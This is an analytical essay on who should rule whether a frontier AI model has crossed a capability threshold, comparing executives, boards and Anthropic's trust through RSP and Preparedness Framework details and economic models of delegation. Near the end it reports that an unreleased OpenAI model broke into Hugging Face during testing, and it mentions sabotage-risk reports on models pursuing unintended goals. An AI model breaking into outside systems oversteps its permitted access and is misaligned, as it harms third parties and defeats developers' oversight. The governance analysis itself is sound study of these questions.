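# Who should decide whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold: executives, the board or a trust

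## What is decided, and who could decide it

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI company names in advance, promising stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. Companies publish their thresholds in a safety framework, which also sets out the safeguards and who decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Governments have since begun to require large developers to publish such frameworks, but the company that built a model still decides whether it has reached a threshold.

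Anthropic (2026), looking back on the policy's first two and a half years, describes its promises as conditional: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, a stricter set of safeguards applies. Such a promise is only as reliable as the decision about whether the condition is met. The formal ruling on whether the model can do the dangerous thing is called the determination, and it may cost the company money, delay its work or reduce its lead over competitors. The candidates for making it are the company's executives, its board of directors and, at Anthropic, an independent trust with the right to choose directors.

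### Two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred, to develop a novel weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

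At the lower threshold, Anthropic applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous content), limits on which users can be exempted from them, constant testing for ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic first planned a series of levels. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above, meant for models several generations away, largely undefined. A level is a set of safeguards, so "ASL-3 model" loosely means a model that runs under ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. In February 2026 it stopped listing controls for future levels and began to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk.

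The threshold for automated AI research is a different sort of thing. The worry is that if AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, every other danger could arrive very quickly. A crossing can happen in two ways. Anthropic's models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. Or progress might undergo a "dramatic acceleration", for which all of the following must hold:

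- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

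Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, so that the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 9. Over two such years it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that doubles its rate of progress gets a factor of about 81 in a single year, rather than 18 (twice 9).

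### Why test results do not settle the matter

Neither threshold is defined by a test score. Anthropic writes that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

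The research threshold includes a number, but the number does not fully settle whether a model has crossed it. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted analysis. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the company's own private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that they had not.

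METR's wider study, with data running into the autumn, did not remove the doubt. It estimated Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That interval includes the threshold of 2. Speed is also only one of the conditions. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold, according to a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much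 of its safety work, accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

These people are well informed and have unusual access, yet they disagree, so somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept. A decider who thinks the evidence is good enough can declare the threshold crossed or issue a clearance, which is a determination that the model is below the threshold and that stronger safeguards are not required. A decider who cannot rule out a crossing can make a precautionary determination and treat the model as if it had crossed. Anthropic writes that it has done this when models came close to a threshold and it could not tell whether they had passed it.

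A company can even rule that a threshold has been met before tests of existing models show it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had determined that the research threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both can be true. The ruling depends on a forecast, so no test result could have produced it by itself.

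### From test to ruling

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, illustrates the usual process. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Staff tested a new model and compiled a report making the positive case that it was far enough below the threshold, since a lack of alarming results was not sufficient. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive charged with carrying out the policy, for a decision.

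Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If it had found that the model had crossed, the company would have had to produce a further document identifying the most pressing risks from a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend and explaining how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had earlier promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise was a sensible hedge, because it is easier to see that a new model is more capable than the last one than to say whether it can replace a junior researcher.

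Anthropic has since moved its main analysis into a Risk Report, which covers many models at once and is published every three to six months. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight numbered claims, two of them with four further claims nested beneath. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anyone judging a document like this has to know enough to find a weak step in a long argument.

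### Setting the threshold and releasing the model

The determination sits between two other decisions, and discussions of AI governance often run the three together.

One decision is where to put the threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), the working test for automated research was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. "Progress" could mean how fast capabilities improve or how productive researchers are, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. In July it added that a model has not crossed the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic describes these changes as attempts to pin down a concept that has proved hard to measure, which is believable. But the same evidence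 can lead to opposite determinations under different wordings, so whoever controls the wording can avoid an unwelcome determination by changing it. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, while its executives make the determinations.

The other decision is whether to release the model. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic does not have to release a model that has been cleared, since it says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. The November ruling on automated research concerned the pace of work inside the company, not a release. The safeguards attached to it include comprehensive logs of critical AI development and ambitious research on security.

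### Officers, directors and trustees

A company's stockholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the company and appoints the chief executive. The chief executive and the other officers hire the staff and run the business day to day. Officers therefore work alongside the people who test the models, while directors mostly see what officers bring them. The chief executive often has a seat on the board too.

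Stockholders can also remove directors and sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic, describing its own structure, concludes that all the main ways company law holds directors accountable push them towards stockholders' financial interests. For most products this does limited harm, because customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect what they risk. But the victim of a weapon built with a model's help had no contract with the company, and so no chance to bargain.

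One partial answer is the public benefit corporation, a legal form that Anthropic adopted in Delaware. Its directors balance the stockholders' financial interests, a public purpose written into the company's charter, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The form legally allows directors to hold back a profitable model, but it gives the public no way to make them do so. Stockholders normally keep the power to elect, remove and sue directors.

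Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for a stated purpose, not for their own gain. Anthropic designed this one to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and gave it a special class of stock with the right to elect and remove some of the directors, eventually a majority. The trustees do not manage the company. Anthropic expected the board to keep making the major decisions, with most directors answerable to the trust as well as to stockholders.

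### Five powers over a determination

To say that a board or a trust "oversees" determinations leaves open what it can actually do. Five powers are easy to confuse:

- *Assessment* is running the tests and working out what the results mean.
- *Recommendation* is proposing a ruling that somebody else is free to reject.
- *Determination* is making the ruling on which the safeguards depend.
- *Consultation or notice* is giving a view before the ruling, or learning of it afterwards, with no vote on it.
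- *Reversal* is setting aside a ruling that somebody else has made and putting another in its place.

Under Anthropic's current policy, staff experts assess the model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and the board and the trust receive notice. The policy does not expressly let either body reverse the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one special case: both bodies must approve the risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already impose. A board can dismiss a chief executive whose rulings it distrusts, which gives it real leverage, but dismissal is a crude remedy and leaves the disputed ruling in place until someone makes a new one.

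### Knowledge, independence and speed

Officers, directors and trustees differ in knowledge, independence and speed. Knowledge is the ability to follow and challenge the evidence, including the parts that the company keeps from the public. Deciders are independent if they have no stake in the answer and nobody who does can punish them for an unwelcome answer. Speed is how long they need to reach a ruling and to revise it if necessary. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold, and eight days later it told them that it had met it. METR's study of the same question took eleven weeks.

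## The trade-off between knowledge and independence

The executives who know the most about an AI company's models also have the most to lose from a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in relationships between boards, managers and company headquarters. They find that a biased expert should sometimes decide anyway, though the argument is weaker for a yes-or-no ruling than for most business decisions.

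### When to declare a threshold crossed

A decider can make two mistakes. One is a needless declaration: ruling that a model has crossed a threshold when it hasn't, and paying for safeguards, delay and lost sales as a result. Call its cost *D*. The other is a missed crossing: clearing a model that is over the threshold and running it without the safeguards it needs. Call the expected harm *M*. If the probability of a crossing is *p*, declaring costs (1 − *p*)*D* on average and clearing costs *pM*. Declaring is therefore cheaper when

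*p* > *D* / (*D* + *M*).

The fraction on the right is the decider's cut-off. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) use the same rule, with different notation, for an organisation that must accept or reject a project of uncertain quality.

If *D* is 1 and *M* is 20, for example, the cut-off is 1/21, or 4.8%. But a company pays for its own safeguards, while most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the company. If a decider bears all of *D* but only a share *s* of *M*, the cut-off becomes *D*/(*D* + *sM*). For a decider who bears a tenth of the harm, the cut-off rises to 1/3, or 33%.

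If a model has a 15% chance of being over the threshold, declaring it over has an expected loss of 0.85. Clearing it has an expected loss of 3 for someone who counts all of the harm, so that person will make a precautionary determination. For someone who counts a tenth of the harm, the expected loss from clearing is only 0.3, so that person will clear the model. Both can be honest, agree on every test result and on the 15% figure, and still rule differently. More testing would end their dispute only if it pushed the probability below 4.8% or above 33%.

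Nobody knows the true values of *D* and *M*, but the cut-offs depend only on their ratio. If *M* is 200 rather than 20, the cut-offs fall to 0.5% and 4.8%. Both deciders are then more cautious, but the one who counts a tenth of the harm still tolerates nearly ten times as much doubt as the other.

### When a biased expert should decide anyway

The cut-off seems to favour whoever takes the most harm into account, assuming that both deciders know the probability. In practice, the executives know it much better.

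In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what happens when a well-informed party advises someone with different aims. Suppose the right level of safeguards for a model is a number between 0 (nothing extra) and 1 (the strictest available), with every value equally likely beforehand. The executives know the number, but the board doesn't. The harm from an error equals the square of its size, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The board wants the right level, while the executives want a level lower by *b*, their bias.

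If the executives decide, they always set the level too low by *b*, so the loss is *b*². If the board decides with no information, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The board could also ask the executives and then decide. With a bias of 0.1, though, it can't take a precise answer at face value. If it did, the executives would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.6. A board that expected this would add 0.1 back, the executives would then subtract 0.2, and exact figures would soon be worthless. Crawford and Sobel proved that only a coarse report survives. In effect, the executives tell the board which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.)

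When the bias is 0.1, the executives can credibly distinguish only two intervals, with the boundary at 0.7. The board responds to a report of "below 0.7" with a level of 0.35, and to "above 0.7" with 0.85. Executives who know the truth is 0.7 want 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. They prefer 0.35 if the truth is lower and 0.85 if it is higher, so they have no reason to lie about the interval. The board's average loss is 0.031.

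*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) gives the general formula for the reverse case, in which a board advises a chief executive. With *N* intervals, the average loss from imprecise advice is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The middle column below uses this formula.

| Executives' bias | Loss if executives decide | Loss if the board decides on their advice | Loss if the board decides uninformed |
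|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the board loses three times as much by taking advice as by handing over the decision. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the executives can't credibly tell the board anything. Above about 0.29, the square root of 1/12, the board does better by guessing than by delegating. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) concluded more generally that the party in charge should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to its own uncertainty. Keeping a veto over the delegated decision usually makes that party worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

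A board that keeps the decision allows for bias in the executives' advice, so its safeguards aren't too weak on average, but it loses some of the detail of what the executives know. When their bias is small, this loss does more harm than the bias would, so an unbiased board does better to let them decide.

A board can also gather its own evidence. Suppose it does so until the variance of its remaining error is *v*. Its expected loss from deciding alone is then *v*, so it should keep the decision once *v* is below *b*², which means its typical error is smaller than the executives' bias. If the bias is 0.1, the board needs evidence that removes 88% of its initial uncertainty, measured as variance. If the bias is 0.2, removing 52% is enough. The more biased the executives are, the less expertise the board needs to decide better than they would. This test is stricter than necessary, because a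 board with its own evidence can still listen to the executives and use whatever is credible.

### Why a yes-or-no ruling is different

A determination has only two practical outcomes, yes or no, because a precautionary determination requires the same safeguards as a finding that the model has crossed the threshold. The argument for delegation changes a great deal when the decision is binary rather than a choice from a continuous scale.

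Garfagnini and colleagues find that if the choice is binary and the board has no evidence of its own, useful advice leads to the same result as delegation. The executives recommend clearance whenever they would have cleared the model themselves, and if the board finds their recommendations worth following, it follows them every time. If the executives are so biased that the board would rather ignore them, delegation would have been a mistake. The board therefore loses nothing by keeping the decision in either case.

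The form of evidence that Garfagnini and colleagues use in their examples can show how much bias makes the executives' clearance too weak for a board to rely on. Suppose again that a model has a 15% chance of being over the threshold, and that the executives see a test result between 0 and 1. If the model is below the threshold, the likelihood of each result rises in proportion to its value. If the model is over it, the likelihood falls in a straight line to zero at a result of 1. With *D* at 1 and *M* at 20, executives who count a tenth of the harm will clear the model on any result above 0.26. Their clearance lowers the probability that the model is over the threshold only to 9.4%, which is about twice the cut-off for a board that counts all of the harm. Such a board should therefore disregard the clearance and declare the threshold crossed.

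Executives who count half of the harm would clear the model only on results above 0.64. When they clear it, the probability that it has crossed the threshold is under 4%, so the board can follow their recommendation. Their recommendation becomes worth following once they count about 36% of the harm. Executives needn't share the board's priorities exactly, but counting only a tenth of the harm is far too little in this example.

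Garfagnini and colleagues find that a board with its own evidence does strictly better by hearing the executives and then deciding than by delegating the decision. The board relies on its own evidence when that evidence is strong in either direction and follows the executives' recommendation when it is inconclusive. If the executives can only recommend clearing the model or declaring the threshold crossed, the board would do equally well by looking at its evidence first and delegating the doubtful cases. The board does better still if the executives report one of three grades instead of two, because it can then weigh a strong recommendation differently from a weak one.

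So the loss of detail seems a poor reason to leave the determination to executives. It matters more when a company chooses how strict the safeguards should be after a crossing, since that choice has many possible answers. The case for letting executives make the ruling itself has to rest instead on the risk that a board would decide in name only, learn less because it has the power to decide, or take too long.

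### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A board with formal authority can always overrule its executives. But if it knows little and its interests aren't too opposed to theirs, it will approve what they propose for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the executives real authority.

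In Aghion and Tirole's model, the board learns enough to make its own choice with probability *E*, and the executives learn enough to make a proposal with probability *e*. The executives' proposal prevails when they are informed and the board isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 20% and *e* is 90%, the executives get their way 72% of the time because the board can't tell whether they are right. Giving the board the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold would change little unless *E* also rose.

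Anything that takes up directors' attention lowers *E*. A board that oversees many activities can study each only briefly. Adding directors may not help, because each then gets a smaller share of the benefit from a good decision and has more reason to leave the reading to others. Aghion and Tirole find that, under a simple assumption about the cost of effort, total scrutiny falls as the number of people sharing the benefit grows.

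In Aghion and Tirole's account, organisations tend to delegate matters that are unimportant to the people at the top, matters on which those people can trust their subordinates, and matters too new for them to have much relevant experience. Determinations about dangerous capabilities are new, which favours delegation. But they are also important, and a mistake could do great harm outside the unit that made it, which favours keeping them at the top. Aghion and Tirole note that companies have traditionally kept decisions with wide effects, such as long-term investment, at headquarters.

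They also warn that subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding things out. This is probably a smaller problem for threshold decisions than for business projects, because a safety framework can require staff to test a model no matter who decides, though it can't make them equally curious about every odd result.

### What executives tell a strict board

A board's real authority depends on information, and the executives control much of it. Adams and Ferreira (2007) consider a chief executive who wants a board's advice but dislikes its interference. A better-informed board gives better advice but also intervenes more, and an independent board is quicker to intervene than a friendly one. If the board is too independent, the chief executive stops sharing information, so shareholders may do better with a less independent board.

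In deciding how much to tell the board, the chief executive weighs the gain from better advice against the increased chance of losing control, multiplied by the value of keeping it. When the question is whether a model has crossed a threshold, the gain is likely to be small, because executives who understand biology tests or automated research better than the directors have little to gain from the directors' advice on them. On this reasoning, a board wouldn't have to be very strict for its executives to start sharing less with it.

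Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result with a different argument. When executives and the board have widely different interests, executives share information more freely if they make the decision, because the board can't use the information to overrule them. When their interests are close, leaving formal authority with the board can encourage communication instead.

Adams and Ferreira's argument treats disclosure as voluntary, which weakens its application to AI companies. They assume that a board can't reliably punish silence, because directors with limited time may not know what information to ask for. A safety framework can settle much of this in advance by listing the required tests, what the report must contain and who must receive it. Mandatory reports work well for what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the recipient can verify without effort or expense. A table of test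 scores comes close to this if the directors can see the underlying data. A senior researcher's opinion that a model couldn't replace a junior colleague is soft information, because the directors can't check it. A reporting rule also can't guarantee that they hear the researcher's doubts about that opinion.

The trade-off also depends on whether the board has a source of information other than the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira find that when a board almost always relies on the chief executive for information, shareholders should never choose a board so strict that the chief executive won't talk to it. When the board can often find things out for itself, shareholders may reasonably accept the chief executive's silence in return for closer oversight. This result is theoretical, and Adams and Ferreira say it would be difficult to test how much managers actually share with their boards.

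### What delay costs, and who pays

An accurate ruling can still come too late. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can start investigating a proposal only after receiving it, while the product steadily becomes obsolete. In their model, the shorter the product's life, the less thoroughly the superior should investigate, and if the life is short enough, the superior should approve the proposal without investigating at all.

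Suppose that a new AI model will be obsolete in 26 weeks, that a board has a steady one-in-four chance each week of finding the right answer, and that approving the executives' proposal unexamined is worth 80% as much, on average, as acting on the right answer. Ignoring interest, the board should investigate for at most 10 weeks, then approve the proposal if it still hasn't found the answer. If unexamined approval is worth only 50% as much, the limit rises to 22 weeks. METR's eleven-week study suggests that delays of this length are realistic.

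In this calculation, the only harm from waiting is lost profit for the party that waits. When the decision is whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, who is harmed by delay depends on what happens to the model in the meantime. If the company holds the model back, delay hurts the company and the customers who would have used it. If the model is already running without stronger safeguards, whether in public or inside the company, delay prolongs the risk to the people it might harm.

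If the earlier costs are spread evenly over 20 weeks, needless safeguards cost 0.05 a week and a missed crossing costs 1 a week. Suppose a review takes eleven weeks and the model has a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold. Leaving the safeguards off during the review causes expected harm of 1.65, while switching them on has an expected needless cost of 0.47. But executives who count only a tenth of that harm see it as about 0.17, so they prefer to leave the safeguards off until the review ends.

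An independent but slow board could make things worse if the model runs without safeguards while the board deliberates. Requiring the safeguards during the review puts the burden of delay on the company and gives the executives a reason to answer the board's questions quickly.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily they can be undone. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate goes ahead and the superior can stop the work later, but does so only if the loss is larger than the cost of stepping in. A company can withdraw a needless declaration and switch the extra safeguards off, though it won't recover the lost time. If someone steals the weights of an under-protected model, no later decision will get them back. Speed is therefore more valuable when switching safeguards on than when clearing a model.

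### Harm to outsiders, and the directors' own biases

These theories usually assume that the board represents the shareholders and that its aims are the right ones. When deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold, the right aims include preventing harm to people outside the company, whom these theories leave out.

Legal liability could make a company take more of the harm into account. Aghion and Tirole cite the legal argument that a superior with direct power to intervene should be liable for harm to third parties when the subordinate can't pay. But a company can't pay more than it has, so if its total assets are worth 2 and the harm is 20, even perfectly enforced liability makes it bear only a tenth of the harm.

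Directors may share some of the executives' bias, perhaps because they own stock. Suppose that, on the scale of safeguards from 0 to 1, the directors want a level that is too low by *c*. If they decide on their own evidence, their expected loss is *v* + *c*², and they should take the decision from the executives only if this is less than *b*². If the executives' bias is 0.1 and the directors' is 0.08, the variance of the directors' remaining error has to be below 0.0036, rather than below 0.01 as it would if the directors were unbiased. If the two biases are equal, the directors can never do better than perfectly informed executives.

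But a board that relies entirely on its executives for information can be more useful if it has a little bias. If the executives have a bias of 0.3, they can tell an unbiased board nothing credible, so it guesses and loses 0.083. A board with a bias of 0.15 is close enough to the executives to get a credible two-interval report. Its total loss, including the loss from its own bias, is 0.066. Dessein's working paper of 2000 identifies the same role for intermediaries, who can limit the loss of control under delegation while preserving enough communication. This argues against choosing the most independent decider available without also providing independent evidence.

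Independent deciders can also be too cautious. A trustee with no financial stake in the company may count all of the harm from a missed crossing but little of the harm from a needless declaration. If the trustee counts only a tenth of *D*, the cut-off falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. The trustee would then declare a threshold crossed at a probability of 1%, while someone who counted both harms in full would clear the model. That mistake would harm both the company's investors and the people who could have used the model safely.

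## How executives make the determination

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the determination to executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it together. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes it after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body. Both companies have rewritten their procedures since 2023, and Anthropic's changes gave its executives more to judge.

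### Anthropic's move from fixed tests to judgement

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on tests that the company specified in advance. A changelog added later indicates that the board had to approve those tests. Staff had to run them every three months and leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A board that approves the tests makes part of the decision before anyone knows how a model will score.

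Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement that staff make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for board approval to be practical. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of better ones. These reasons are sensible, but replacing the fixed tests moved a judgement from the board, which made it before the results came in, to executives, who make it afterwards.

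Version 2.2, from May 2025, sets out the resulting procedure in five steps:

1. Staff check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. It counts as such after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If it falls short of both, no further testing is necessary, although the Responsible Scaling Officer can order it anyway.
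2. In full testing, staff map the ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe and run experiments to show that it lacks the necessary skills. They also have to show that a realistic attacker couldn't draw those skills out, which means testing versions without safety training. Finally, they forecast how much the results might improve before the next round.
3. Staff compile a Capability Report with the findings, the case that the threshold is far enough away, and a recommendation about deployment. The policy doesn't assign the report to a particular team.
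4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the determination and decide any questions about deployment.
5. If they decide to deploy, they send their decision, the report and any comments on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

Anthropic aims to finish the testing and the ruling within about a month.

In the fourth step, the two executives decide whether the company has "sufficiently established that we are unlikely to reach the Capability Threshold". If it hasn't, they make a precautionary determination. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a clearance, which protects against wishful thinking. But Anthropic doesn't put a number on "unlikely". In ordinary English the word fits both of the cut-offs in the earlier example, 4.8% and 33%, so it wouldn't settle whether to clear a model with a 15% chance of being over the threshold.

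Anthropic also doesn't say what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions based on the assessments, so the most natural reading is that both must agree. Suppose the chief executive counts a tenth of the harm and the officer counts half, which gives the officer a cut-off of 9.1%. The model with a 15% chance then gets stronger safeguards if both must clear it, but not if either can clear it alone. When both must sign, the more cautious person's cut-off applies, so the officer adds protection only if they are more cautious than the chief executive and secure enough to refuse.

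Anthropic generally collects views from internal teams and outside experts after the decision, to improve its methods next time. On high-stakes issues, the two executives "will likely" ask for comments before they decide. The board and the trust see the documents before deployment, but the policy sets no waiting period in which they could object.

The officer has one option short of declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. If the model is only just below it, the officer may restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards are ready. This gives an uneasy officer a way to act, but it also makes a doubtful model easier to clear.

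### What a crossing costs the people who declare it

The chief executive and the officer also decide whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough, based on a Safeguards Report written by staff, and they renew their approval at least once a year. If the full safeguards aren't ready, they can approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network.

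Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if interim measures weren't adequate, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It also promised to pause the training of models at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these steps rarely, but anyone ruling on a threshold knew that declaring it crossed might lead to them.

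Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Where its own protections fall short of its recommendations, Anthropic promises to describe the gap in its Risk Report. That should make some crossings less burdensome to declare. If the burden of a needless declaration falls to a quarter of its former level, the probability cut-off for an executive who counts a tenth of the harm drops from 33% to 11%. But if a declaration brings weaker safeguards, it also prevents less harm. If the burden and the harm prevented shrink by the same factor, the cut-off stays the same and the declaration benefits everyone else less.

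Later revisions, up to the current version 3.4, left the determination with the same two executives. In version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust new powers over the outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3, a month later, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules for reporting on individual models between regular reports.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

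OpenAI released its first framework in December 2023, two months after setting up a Preparedness team to study catastrophic risks. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the team tested models and wrote reports, which were the basis for recommendations to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership. The board could veto the leadership's decisions. OpenAI scored each model on a four-level scale and would deploy only those that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. That score combined what the model could do with how well the safeguards worked, so an optimistic view of the safeguards could hide a dangerous capability.

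Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI now writes one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, as Anthropic does. The framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that crosses a High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that crosses a Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards, so a Critical determination could stop work on the company's most valuable project.

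OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it hasn't and recommend no further action, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

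In an appendix, OpenAI gives "all final decisions" to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, including the decision to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. It can also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". So although OpenAI uses the word "determine" for the group's finding, in practice that finding is a recommendation and the chief executive makes the determination. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had also described the group as a body that makes recommendations to leadership.

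The group does have some authority of its own. It decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear, and a model outside the framework never gets a determination. It approves the threat models, the company's accounts of how a given ability could lead to severe harm. It can also order deeper studies of models that may be close to a Critical threshold.

The two companies differ in who controls the wording of the thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, changes to the framework go through the ordinary process, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. Unless the board steps in, OpenAI's chief executive can therefore both decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and approve a new definition of that threshold.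 An executive who wanted to avoid a costly ruling could do so more easily at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a threshold determination as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out a crossing, even without direct evidence of one. The document refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of who decides, although it gives the board of the company's Irish subsidiary a role in overseeing risk for European purposes. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

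Less than three months later, OpenAI said it was rewriting that framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. Two things had prompted the change. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had also concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

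In September, OpenAI announced that it was working on a framework for safer reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the framework covers only that stage and not deployment, so it doesn't specify who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

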